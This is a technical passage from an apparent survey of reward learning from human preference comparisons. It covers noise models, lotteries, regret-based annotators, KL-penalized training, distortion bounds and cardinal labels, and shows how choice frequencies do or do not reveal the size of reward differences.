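Skalse and colleagues caution that the exact form of the noise matters. Many kinds of noise preserve the order of the options, because rounding the choice probabilities to 0 or 1 recovers it for any annotator who picks the better option more than half the time. Softmax noise also reveals information about the magnitudes of reward differences, but many other kinds, such as a fixed error rate, do not.

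Softmax choices also stop revealing how large reward differences are if the precision β varies between pairs in an unknown way. Log-odds of 2, 1 and 3 for A over B, B over C and A over C fit rewards of 3, 1 and 0 with β = 1. They also fit rewards of 100, 1 and 0 if β is 2/99 for A against B, 1 for B against C and 3/100 for A against C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves this in general for annotators whose attention varies between pairs. It also considers annotators who lean towards one option by default. If these leanings are unknown and can differ for every pair, any rewards fit the choices, so even the order of the rewards is lost. More comparisons of the same kind or a larger reward model would not recover the missing information.

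The assumption of unlimited data also matters. If annotators judge each pair only once, the developer has no estimated choice probabilities to round, and the softmax annotator's label is less reliable than the deterministic annotator's.

### Choices between lotteries

A deterministic annotator can reveal magnitudes by choosing between gambles. Suppose the developer offers a choice between response B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. An annotator who picks the higher average reward compares r_B with p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_C, and is indifferent when

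p = (r_B − r_C) / (r_A − r_C).

Suppose the annotator chooses between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If A, B and C have rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the annotator switches to the lottery when p passes 1/3. If the rewards are 100, 1 and 0, the switch comes at 1/100. The developer can find the switching point by bisection and use it to work out where B's reward lies between those of C and A, but not the reward's zero point or unit. Theorem 3.12 is the version of this result for trajectories, which Skalse and colleagues derive from the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem.

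Whitfill and Slocum apply the idea to language models by treating each model as a collection of lotteries, since it returns different responses to a prompt with different probabilities. They prove that if a developer's preferences between whole models satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, these preferences determine reward up to a constant for each prompt and a single scale shared by all prompts. The choices of a softmax annotator with an unknown but constant β determine reward to the same extent. Asking directly for preferences between whole models is slow, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeler might take weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3.

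The scale that lotteries produce also depends on the assumption that annotators rank lotteries by average reward. If annotators dislike risk for its own sake, the scale reflects both how good they find a response and how they feel about risk. The experiments with repeated choices also found that very few people choose between lotteries deterministically.

### A risky action with the same labels and a different best choice

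Knox and colleagues show how noiseless comparisons can leave the best action unknown. Their example is a task with one decision. The safe action always gives a reward of 0, while the risky action gives r_win or −10 with equal probability. The risky action's average reward is (r_win − 10)/2, so it is better when r_win is above 10.

The annotator sees clips of what happened and compares their total reward, which Knox and colleagues call partial return. The possible clips are a win, a safe outcome and a loss. A deterministic annotator ranks them in that order for any positive r_win, so the ranking doesn't reveal how large r_win is. This illustrates their Theorem 3.2, that noiseless comparisons of partial return don't always identify the best policy.

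| | r_win = 11 | r_win = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the risky action | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best action | Risky | Safe |
| Deterministic annotator picks win over safe | 100% | 100% |
| Deterministic annotator picks safe over loss | 100% | 100% |
| Softmax annotator (β = 0.1) picks win over safe | 75.0% | 71.1% |
| Softmax annotator (β = 0.1) picks safe over loss | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The softmax annotator chooses the win over the safe outcome with log-odds β·r_win, and the safe outcome over the loss with log-odds 10β. The developer can find the best action without knowing β by comparing the two. If the annotator picks the win over the safe outcome more reliably than the safe outcome over the loss, r_win must be above 10 and the risk is worth taking.

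This check is much harder when the annotator is precise. At β = 1, a softmax annotator would pick the safe outcome over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,100. Unlimited data is still enough to distinguish the two cases.

### Tasks that can end early

Noiseless comparisons can also fail to reveal the best behavior in a deterministic task. In another task like those Knox and colleagues construct, an agent can quit immediately or take a side route of two steps. Quitting has a reward of −3. If each step of the side route has a reward of −1, the route totals −2 and is better than quitting. If each step instead has a reward of −2, the route totals −4 and quitting is better. An annotator who compares single steps without noise gives the same labels in both cases, because quitting is always the worst single step.

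Softmax noise doesn't solve this problem if all the clips have the same length. With β known, the annotator's choices reveal that the reward for quitting is 2 lower than for any other step. Subtracting 2 from every reward preserves that difference, but quitting now gives −5 and each other step −3. The side route then totals −6, so quitting becomes the better choice. When episodes can differ in length, adding a constant to each step's reward can change the best policy, and comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal that constant.

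Knox and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Its best policy is to get there quickly, but shifting the reward to +1 per step makes it best never to arrive. Their experiments in such tasks failed catastrophically until they adjusted the method, and they note that researchers commonly avoid the problem by forcing every episode to have the same length.

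Skalse and colleagues reach a more favorable result in Theorem 3.8 because their annotators compare fragments of different lengths. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the total reward of a two-step fragment more than that of a one-step fragment, so the comparisons reveal the constant. The problem doesn't arise for language models if each complete response gets a single reward, because every episode then has one step and the free constant for each prompt doesn't change which response is best.

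### Annotators who judge decisions instead of outcomes

Knox and colleagues argue that people may not judge clips by total reward. They compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The scrape has a negative reward, so the clip of the approaching crash has the higher total. They suspect most viewers would still prefer the escape.

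They propose that annotators instead judge each clip by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. For a single action a in state s,

regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

where V*(s) is the average future reward of an agent that acts optimally from s, and Q*(s, a) is the average future reward if it takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. The regret of a clip is the sum over its actions. The best action always has a regret of zero, however badly it turns out.

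This changes the deterministic annotator's labels in the risky task so that they now reveal the best action. With r_win at 11, taking the risk has no regret and playing safe has a regret of 0.5, so the annotator prefers even a loss to the safe outcome. With r_win at 9, playing safe has no regret and taking the risk has a regret of 0.5, so the annotator prefers the safe outcome even to a win.

According to their Theorem 3.1, this works in every task they consider, with or without noise, as long as the annotator picks the clip with less regret more than half the time and is evenly split when the regrets are equal. The proof starts from the fact that regret can't be negative, so the clips with zero regret are at the top of the annotator's ranking. These are exactly the clips in which every action is optimal. Unlimited comparisons of all clips of a given length identify these clips, which together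 contain every optimal action in every state.

The deterministic regret annotator still doesn't reveal how large the rewards are. The labels are the same whether r_win is 1,000 or 11. If the chance of winning later fell from 50 to 40 percent, the risky action's average reward would be 394 with r_win at 1,000 and −1.6 with r_win at 11. A developer with only the old labels wouldn't know which action was now better. A softmax annotator who compared the outcomes themselves would have revealed the ratio of the win to the loss, and the developer could use that ratio to work out the new best action.

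The regret model also requires much more of annotators. To prefer a loss to a safe outcome, an annotator must know the odds and the possible rewards, and have worked out that the risk was worth taking. The labels then identify the best policy because the annotator has already found it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less plausible for annotators with less expertise. They also suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training and interface design influence which they judge.

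Knox and colleagues asked people recruited online to compare clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid of roads. The vehicle gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties and bonuses along the way. Regret predicted their preferences better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies. But actions in this game had no random outcomes, so the experiment didn't test whether people would prefer a good decision that turned out badly, as the regret annotator does in the risky task.

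Regret and reward rank finished responses to the same prompt in the same order. Knox and colleagues note that the regret model reduces to partial return when two clips start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Finished responses from a language model meet these conditions, because the text changes only through the tokens that the model adds. A response's regret is the highest reward available for that prompt minus its own reward, so the response with less regret is the one with more reward. A deterministic annotator who compares finished responses by regret therefore reveals only their order by reward.

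## Which decisions need more than the order of rewards

A developer picking the best of several responses to one prompt needs only the order of their rewards. Training a policy usually requires more than the order, because the training objective weighs reward against a penalty, and because improving responses to some prompts can make responses to others worse.

### Picking the best response to one prompt

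Suppose a program samples several responses to a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest reward. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 3, 1 and 0, it shows A, and it would still show A if the rewards changed but ranked the responses in the same order.

Developers call this best-of-n sampling when the program draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the top one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) defines the resulting policy using only this maximum. If the reference model produces A, B and C equally often and n is 4, the program returns A unless all four draws miss it, so the probability of A is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or 0.80. B has a probability of 0.19 and C of 0.01. These probabilities are the same whether the rewards are 3, 1 and 0 or 3, 2.99 and 0. Best-of-n sampling therefore improves a model's responses using only the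 order of the rewards, though the program has to generate n responses every time.

The order of rewards is enough here because the program chooses between finished responses. A choice between actions with uncertain outcomes, like the risky action described earlier, can depend on the size of the rewards even when there is only one decision.

Most reward model benchmarks also test only the order of rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that they measure accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. A reward model could score 100 percent and still get the relative sizes of the reward differences badly wrong.

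### Training a policy with a KL penalty

A KL penalty makes magnitudes matter even on a single prompt. Moving a little probability from response j to response i raises the average reward in proportion to r_i − r_j, but it also changes the penalty. At the best policy the two effects cancel for every pair, which gives

log(π(i)/π(j)) = log(π_ref(i)/π_ref(j)) + (r_i − r_j)/λ.

This is the earlier formula for the best policy, applied to two responses. The difference between their rewards determines how far the policy shifts probability from one to the other.

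In the table, the starting policy is uniform and λ = 1. The true rewards are 3, 1 and 0, but the developer trains on the rewards in the first column, which all rank the responses correctly. The last column is the average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Rewards used in training | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average true reward | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 2.65 | 2.07 |
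| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.24 | 1.97 |
| 3, 2.99, 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 1.65 |
| 100, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 1.90 |

Training on 3, 2.99 and 0 produces a policy that gives the mediocre response B about as often as A. Training on 100, 1 and 0 produces the highest average reward but moves the policy further from the reference model than the objective allows for. Magnitudes are needed here because the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. If the true rewards were free of error and the developer had no other reason to stay near the reference model, the order would be enough, because always answering A would be best.

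The probabilities in the first row match those of a softmax annotator with β = 1 who picks from all three responses, but only because the starting policy is uniform and λ is 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that training with the standard KL penalty doesn't generally match annotators' choice probabilities. It also notes that a uniform starting policy is impractical for language models because the number of possible responses is exponentially large.

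Part of the damage in the table comes from the overall scale of the rewards, which a developer can correct for by adjusting λ. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that penalizing KL divergence is equivalent to maximizing reward under a cap on the divergence. Under a cap, doubling all the rewards doesn't change the best policy. Suppose the developer trains on 2, 1 and 0 but adjusts λ until the policy is as far from the reference model as the policy in the first row. The probabilities become 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02, so getting the ratio of the gaps wrong by a factor of two lowers the average true reward only from 2.65 to 2.64.

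Adjusting λ doesn't help when the reward scale is wrong by different amounts on different prompts. Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each, and the better response's reward is higher by 3 on the first prompt and by 0.3 on the second. Starting from an even split with λ = 1, training on the true rewards gives the better response a probability of 0.95 on the first prompt and 0.57 on the second, which raises the total reward over both prompts by 1.38. If the developer swaps the two gaps, the total KL divergence is the same but the total reward rises by only 0.36. Changing λ strengthens or weakens both shifts together, so it can't make the shift on the first prompt the larger one.

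Some researchers deliberately change the magnitudes of rewards. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) passes rewards through a log-sigmoid function, which preserves their order but shrinks the differences between responses that already score well. Training then stops increasing the policy's KL divergence to improve those responses further. When training for helpfulness, the researchers needed KL weights of 0.02 to 0.12 to reach the same divergence that raw rewards reached with weights of 0.08 to 0.22.

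Magnitudes also affect how fast a policy learns. Razin and colleagues prove that training by policy gradient, the usual family of reinforcement learning methods, is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the responses that the policy is likely to produce. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those rewards, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. A reward model with perfect accuracy can therefore train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. But the magnitudes that train a policy fastest may differ from the annotator's. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that a proxy reward model could give better results than the true reward if its rewards for the responses differed more.

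### When one model has to serve many prompts

Models have limited capacity, so training that improves one kind of answer can make another kind worse. A model that could learn the best response to each prompt separately would not have to weigh one prompt against another. Whitfill and Slocum, whose impossibility theorem rests on trade-offs between prompts, tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but on 27 percent of the examples it ended higher than it began. Chance or overfitting may explain some of these increases, but the policy still got worse on some prompts while it improved on others, and the labels did not indicate which prompts mattered more.

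Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) describe this problem with a simple model of post-training. They assume that pretraining has already given the language model a fixed set of capabilities, such as answering directly or checking each step, and that post-training only changes how it chooses among them. The language model converts each prompt into one of a limited number of internal representations, then picks a capability based on that representation, possibly at random. If two prompts have the same representation, the language model is equally likely to use any given capability on either one.

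Suppose a model can answer directly or carefully, and can't tell easy prompts from hard ones. Eighty percent of prompts are easy. A deterministic annotator would give identical labels under both sets of rewards in the table, preferring the direct answer on easy prompts and the careful answer on hard ones.

| | Direct | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: easy prompts | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Case 1: hard prompts | 0 | 0.9 |
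| Case 1: average | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Case 2: easy prompts | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Case 2: hard prompts | 0 | 0.9 |
| Case 2: average | 0.80 | 0.34 |

In case 1 the model should always answer carefully, and in case 2 it should always answer directly. If the model could tell easy prompts from hard ones, it would answer the easy ones directly and the hard ones carefully in both cases, and the developer would need only the labels.

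The careful answer in case 1 is what Zhao and colleagues call a compromise candidate, one that does well on every prompt but loses most head-to-head comparisons, usually by a little. A training method that counts every win equally will pick the direct answer, which wins 80 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues compare RLHF to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how many head-to-head comparisons they win, and find that it fails mainly on compromise candidates.

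### How much perfect labels can cost

Theorem 3.3 in the same paper gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, assuming that prompts far outnumber both capabilities and representations. For any pretrained model and any training algorithm, even with noiseless labels for every pair, there is some reward function for which the best model the algorithm could have reached has a higher average reward than the one it produces. The ratio of the two average rewards grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of capabilities.

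The proof works by choosing rewards that fit the labels but suit the trained model badly. Suppose there are 100 capabilities and ten equally large groups of prompts that the model can't tell apart. Each group has a different favorite capability and ranks the others in a common order. Because the trained model uses the same mix of capabilities for all ten groups, at least one group's favorite has a probability of 0.1 or less in that mix. Say this is group 7. The labels allow for the possibility that prompts in group 7 have a reward of 1 for their favorite and almost nothing for the rest, while all other prompts have a reward of about 0.01 for every capability. Then:

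- The trained model averages at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019.
- A model that always uses group 7's favorite averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, which is 5.7 times as much.

A different mix wouldn't help, because it would leave some other group's favorite with a probability of 0.1 or less. With 10,000 capabilities and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of 51. To show that such groups always exist, Zhao and colleagues assign prompts to groups at random. With enough prompts, any routing that a limited model can learn then treats the groups almost alike.

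Researchers who study voting call this factor distortion. It is a ratio of averages, so it depends on where zero lies. Adding 1 to every reward in the example would leave the labels and the shortfall of 0.09 unchanged, but would shrink the factor from 5.7 to 1.09. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that every algorithm does badly on some reward function, not that it is likely to do badly on the annotator's actual one. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, note that distortion is designed for utilities with minimal structure, whereas many approaches to alignment represent the alternatives as vectors of features. Such structure can let order alone reveal something about magnitudes, as with the exchange rate between facts and words.

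### When choice frequencies settle the trade-off

The theorem assumes noiseless labels, and a softmax annotator's choice frequencies contain the missing magnitudes. Zhao and colleagues respond with Theorem 3.4, which concerns a different noisy annotator. This annotator's odds equal the ratio of the two utilities:

P(i over j) = u_i / (u_i + u_j).

Multiplying every utility on a prompt by the same number leaves these odds unchanged, so the data don't determine how much each prompt matters. Suppose a model has to give either the direct answer to both of two prompts or the careful answer to both.

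| | Prompt 1: direct, careful | Prompt 2: direct, careful | Total for direct | Total for careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Case 2 | 0.09, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

In both cases the annotator prefers the direct answer on prompt 1 and the careful answer on prompt 2, each with odds of 9 to 1. The developer cannot learn which answer the model should use from any number of repeated choices. Theorem 3.4 shows that with this annotator the worst-case factor grows at least in proportion to the number of capabilities. This is worse than the square root in Theorem 3.3, even though these choices contain more information. The reason is that Theorem 3.4 lets some prompts matter far more than others, while Theorem 3.3 holds even when the utilities on each prompt sum to 1.

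Under the softmax rule with β = 1, the same 9-to-1 odds mean a reward difference of log 9, or about 2.2. The direct answer is 2.2 better on prompt 1 and 2.2 worse on prompt 2, so the two answers are equally good overall. The rewards on each prompt are still known only up to a constant, but that constant adds the same amount to every model's average reward, so it can't change which model is best. If β varied between prompts in an unknown way, though, the developer again couldn't tell which model is best, as in the table.

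The two rules are the same model of choice, but they give different quantities to average. Setting r = log u turns one formula into the other, just as it turns Zermelo's strengths into softmax rewards, and adding a constant to log u multiplies u by a constant factor. Both rules therefore fit any record of choices equally well. A developer who trains a standard reward model and maximizes its average output is maximizing the average of log u. This is the right objective only if the developer wants a higher average of log u rather than of u, and choice data can't show which of the two to average.

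### Asking a few questions about magnitude

Zhao and colleagues suggest collecting a small amount of cardinal data, for example by having annotators flag especially poor responses or say how strong a preference is. In the example with easy and hard prompts, it would be enough to ask whether the careful answer to easy prompts is at least half as good as the direct one. The annotator would say yes in case 1, where the rewards are 0.9 and 1.0, and no in case 2, where they are 0.2 and 1.0.

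They take their guarantee from Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019). *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* studies elections in which each voter ranks m candidates and answers a few questions about their value. In the analogy, prompts are the voters and capabilities are the candidates. The method searches each voter's ranking for the last candidate worth at least half as much as the favorite, then for the last one worth at least a quarter, and so on. It treats the candidates between two such points as equally valuable, then elects the candidate with the highest estimated total value across voters.

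Each question halves the part of the ranking left to search, so a search takes about log₂ m questions, and about log₂ m searches are enough. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that the worst-case factor then stays below a constant, however many candidates there are.

| Questions about value per voter | Worst-case factor grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| None, winner picked by a fixed rule | m² |
| None, winner picked partly at random | about √m |
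| One | m |
| About log m | at most √m |
| About log² m | does not grow |

The guarantee still holds, with a worse constant, if each answer is only within a constant factor of the truth. Voters can also answer yes-or-no questions such as "is this at least twice as good as that?", as long as their values are on a common scale.

For 1,000 capabilities, log² m is about 100 questions per prompt. That is far fewer than the roughly 9,000 comparisons it takes to sort 1,000 items, but many preference datasets contain only one comparison per prompt. The guarantee also comes from elections with a single winner, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is different because a model can route different prompts to different capabilities.

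They mention that an easier workaround is to tell annotators to call two responses tied unless one is significantly better. In case 1, the annotator would then report ties on easy prompts and prefer the careful answer on hard ones, so the careful answer would win. They expect this to work only for a narrow set of problems where a rough measure of success, such as right or wrong, is enough.

### Backtracking as a compromise candidate

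Zhao and colleagues think that compromise candidates are common in reasoning. Their main example is backtracking, in which a model stops to check or redo an earlier step. This lengthens answers to easy problems but corrects some answers to hard ones. They had another language model classify each instance of backtracking in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's responses to ten problems, and it classified the vast majority as unnecessary. They conclude that R1 had learned to backtrack as a general habit because it couldn't identify when backtracking was needed.

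They then tested whether preference labels would discourage backtracking. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten solutions to each of 50 questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 50 from LiveBench, a broader benchmark. The researchers picked two correct solutions to the same question, one with backtracking and one without, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, chose between them.

| Solutions compared | Instructions to the judge | LiveBench: with / without backtracking | MATH: with / without backtracking |
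|---|---|---|---|
| Longest with, shortest without | Standard | 41% / 52% | 22% / 78% |
| Longest with, shortest without | Minimal | 30% / 70% | 6% / 94% |
| Shortest of each | Standard | 44% / 56% | 28% / 72% |
| Shortest of each | Minimal | 30% / 70% | 22% / 78% |

The judge favored solutions without backtracking in every row, including those that partly control for length. But the samples are small, because the researchers could use only questions with a correct solution of each kind. The LiveBench percentages are consistent with a total of 27 pairs. Under the standard instructions, 41 against 52 percent would then be 11 pairs against 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The results on MATH are more lopsided.

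The annotator was a language model, and human annotators might choose differently. The standard instructions were to value answers that aren't overly long or rambling, which counts directly against backtracking. Because both solutions in each pair were correct, a preference for the cleaner one may be reasonable. To show that backtracking is a compromise candidate, the researchers would also need to measure how much it helps on problems where the direct solution fails, and compare that gain with the disadvantage of longer answers elsewhere. They didn't train a model on the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much backtracking RLHF would remove.

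## Whether choice frequencies measure strength of preference

Suppose annotators choose the better response 88 percent of the time on one prompt and 73 percent of the time on another. The log-odds are 2 and 1, so a developer who assumes the softmax rule concludes that the first improvement is worth twice as much as the second. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Annotators' choices vary when they judge the same pair again.
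2. Their choices vary less as the reward gap grows.
3. The developer knows the response curve.
4. The same curve, with the same β, applies to every pair and every prompt.

The experiments with repeated choices between lotteries support the first two premises, at least on average. Most people contradicted themselves, and they did so less often when the gap was larger. The other two premises have much less support, and the two-to-one ratio depends on both.

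### When the assumed curve is wrong

The table gives the reward gap that a developer with unlimited judgments of every pair would infer by assuming the softmax rule with β = 1 when the annotators follow another rule. The normal curve agrees with the logistic one at a gap of 1.

| True gap | Normal curve | Softmax with 10% random answers | Fixed error rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
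| 2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 21.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

If annotators follow the normal curve, the developer overestimates large gaps. If some answers are random, the developer underestimates them, and gaps of 5 and 10 look almost the same. The largest gap in the table is ten times the smallest, but the developer would estimate a ratio of about 22 in the first case and 3.3 in the second. The developer still ranks the gaps correctly in both cases, but couldn't do so if annotators had the same error rate for every gap.

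Even a few careless answers make estimates of large gaps in reward unreliable. If annotators answer 1 percent of comparisons at random, they pick the worse option in about half of those, so the log-odds of choosing the better option can't exceed log(0.995/0.005), or about 5.3, however large the true gap is.

### Measuring gaps without knowing the curve

A developer who collects enough different comparisons doesn't have to assume a particular curve. The economist Gérard Debreu showed this in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). His conditions, for any options a, b, c and d, are:

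- **Balance:** P(a over b) + P(b over a) = 1.
- **Quadruple condition:** P(a over b) ≤ P(c over d) exactly when P(a over c) ≤ P(b over d).
- **Solvability:** if a probability q lies between P(a over b) and P(a over d), there is an option c with P(a over c) = q.

If choices meet these conditions, some utility function u satisfies

P(a over b) ≤ P(c over d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≤ u(c) − u(d),

and u is unique up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. The quadruple condition is necessary because both of its inequalities amount to u(a) + u(d) ≤ u(b) + u(c).

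If responses A, B and C have rewards 3, 1 and 0, their three choice frequencies fit a gap of 2 between A and B and a gap of 1 between B and C under the logistic curve. The same frequencies also fit gaps of 1.1 and 1 under a different curve. The developer can tell these apart if they find a fourth response, M, such that annotators choose A over M, M over B, and B over C each 73 percent of the time. Equal frequencies mean equal gaps under any rising curve, so the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C. The developer then also knows three points on the curve, because annotators choose the better response 73 percent of the time at a gap of 1, 88 percent at 2 and 95 percent at 3.

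To find M, the developer has to generate candidates until one falls in the right place. The developer also needs about 2,000 judgments of a pair to measure a frequency near 73 percent to within two percentage points. An error of that size shifts the estimated gap by about a tenth of a step.

The quadruple condition can also fail, and then no curve relating reward differences to choice frequencies fits the data. It fails in the earlier typo example, where R and S must have equal reward but R′, the corrected version of R, beats R far more often than it beats S.

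Ryan (2018), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, constructs a less obvious case in which the quadruple condition fails. An option with score x is chosen over one with a lower score y with probability 1/2 + x²(x − y)/2. The higher-scoring option is always more likely to be chosen, so there are no cycles. Scores of 1 against 7/8 and 1/2 against 0 give the same probability, 56 percent. The quadruple condition then requires 1 against 1/2 to give the same probability as 7/8 against 0, but the formula gives 75 and 83 percent. Therefore, no rescaling of the scores can make these probabilities depend only on score differences.

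Ryan also discusses an experiment on lotteries by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (1998). If people weigh outcomes by their probabilities and choose according to the difference in expected utility, then replacing a component that two lotteries share with the same new component in both shouldn't change how often people choose each lottery. The data strongly contradicted this prediction. Expected utility could be wrong, the assumption that only differences matter could be wrong, or both could be. Ryan splits the prediction into two conditions so that researchers can test them separately.

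If Debreu's conditions hold, they show only that some scale of differences explains how consistently people choose. According to Baccelli and Mongin (2016), the philosopher Patrick Suppes held that utility represents differences in preference but is still tied to choices. A developer who interprets Debreu's scale this way has to assume that annotators choose more consistently because the better option matters more to them, rather than because it is easier to see that it is better.

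### What a learning algorithm needs to know

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) analyzes a method that depends directly on the response curve. The method has annotators compare a new trajectory with one fixed trajectory many times, averages the answers, and finds the reward difference that would produce that average. It skips these comparisons if earlier answers already determine the reward closely enough. It then passes the estimated rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

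Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with no more trajectories than it would need if it saw the rewards, provided it tolerates small errors in them. They assume that the developer knows the curve, that it equals one half at zero, and that its slope is at least some positive number α at every possible reward difference.

Without these assumptions, the best policy can be impossible to determine. This can happen when the curve is unknown, even if there are only two candidate curves (Lemma 2). It can also happen when the slope has no positive lower bound, as with the deterministic rule, whose curve is flat everywhere except at zero (Lemma 3).

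When the curve is unknown, the same choice frequencies fit both sets of rewards for A, B and C, each with its own curve, even though the two sets can lead to different decisions. Suppose a policy can either produce B for certain or take a gamble that gives A with probability 0.4 and C otherwise. The gamble averages 1.2 with rewards of 3, 1 and 0, which makes it better than B, but 0.84 with rewards of 2.1, 1 and 0, which makes it worse.

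This doesn't contradict Debreu, because his solvability condition guarantees that intermediate options like M exist. Wang and colleagues let annotators compare only trajectories the algorithm has generated, and a task with few possible outcomes may not contain the intermediate ones. A developer working with a language model can usually generate more responses.

Even when the curve is known, measuring strength of preference can require many questions where the curve is nearly flat. The number of questions in the guarantee grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the curve over the allowed range of differences. The slope of the logistic curve is 0.197 at a difference of 1 and 0.0066 at a difference of 5, so allowing differences up to 5 instead of 1 multiplies 1/α² by almost 900.

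### When precision differs between prompts

Suppose the better response has the same reward advantage on three prompts, but annotators find some prompts easier to judge than others. The developer assumes β = 1 for all three.

| Prompt | True gap | True β | Better response chosen | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic question | 1 | 3 | 95% | 3 |
| Request for travel tips | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 |
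| Legal question | 1 | 0.3 | 57% | 0.3 |

The developer concludes that improving the arithmetic answer is worth ten times as much as improving the legal one. If training starts from an even split between the two responses and uses a KL weight λ of 1, the policy will give the better answer 95 percent of the time on arithmetic and 57 percent of the time on law. If it were trained on the true rewards, it would give the better answer 73 percent of the time on both.

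More judgments would only make the developer more certain of the wrong gaps. Debreu's conditions don't help either, because checking the quadruple condition across prompts would require annotators to choose between an answer to the arithmetic question and an answer to the legal one, and ordinary preference data doesn't include such choices. A developer can build a scale of equal steps for each prompt, but the steps for two prompts are the same size only if the annotators are equally precise on both. The developer can therefore use ordinary comparisons to test whether one curve fits all the responses to a prompt, but not whether the same curve applies to other prompts.

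### A spelling slip and dangerous medical advice

Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which choice frequencies seem plainly misleading. In one comparison, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error. In a second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Annotators would reject the worse response almost every time in both comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as about equally important.

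A defender of the softmax rule could reply that "almost every time" is compatible with a wide range of gaps, since a frequency of 99 percent implies a gap of 4.6 and 99.99 percent implies 9.2. This reply works only if nearly all answers are careful. If 1 percent are random, the inferred gaps become 4.2 and 5.3. The reply also doesn't explain the spelling error, because with one β for all pairs, a trivial improvement should win only slightly more than half the time. People reject the misspelled version so reliably because nothing else differs and the error is easy to see, so how often they reject it depends on how visible the error is as well as on how much they mind it.

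The frequencies could even rank the two improvements in the wrong order. If the medical error is a wrong dose, untrained annotators might spot it only 80 percent of the time, which implies a gap of 1.4. The spelling error would then seem more than three times as important.

The risk is greatest when the two errors occur on different prompts. If they occur in answers to the same prompt, annotators can compare the accurate but misspelled answer with the dangerous one, and their choice shows which error is worse.

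Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem covers only labels that record which response is better, so it doesn't settle whether frequencies measure importance. They argue against relying on frequencies by giving the spelling example and pointing out that most datasets contain only one judgment per pair.

### Asking annotators what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose having labelers pick the better response and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. For some of the data, labelers instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, judged over 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by Anthropic. The labelers reported that choosing and giving a value took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing.

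The answers in Whitfill and Slocum's examples look sensible. One labeler gave a value of 6.34 to replacing an answer that contained only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a proper explanation of data structures. Choosing the better of two adequate explanations of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13.

To train on these values, they replace the usual loss with a squared error,

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²,

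where w is the stated payment. They call the version that trains a policy directly CDPO, for cardinal direct preference optimization. If payments equal reward differences, and the data cover every pair, training on them leads to the preferred model. This requires more than that labelers pay more for bigger improvements. An improvement worth $5 has to matter exactly five times as much as one worth $1.

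Stated payments have their own biases. No money changed hands, so labelers lost nothing by exaggerating. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from experimental economics that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly, but that evidence isn't about chatbot answers. People with more money may also state higher amounts. Dividing each labeler's values by their standard deviation corrects for this, but also removes any real differences in how much labelers care. The labelers earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to guess what others would say. On a small set of shared examples, they agreed about 67 percent of the time.

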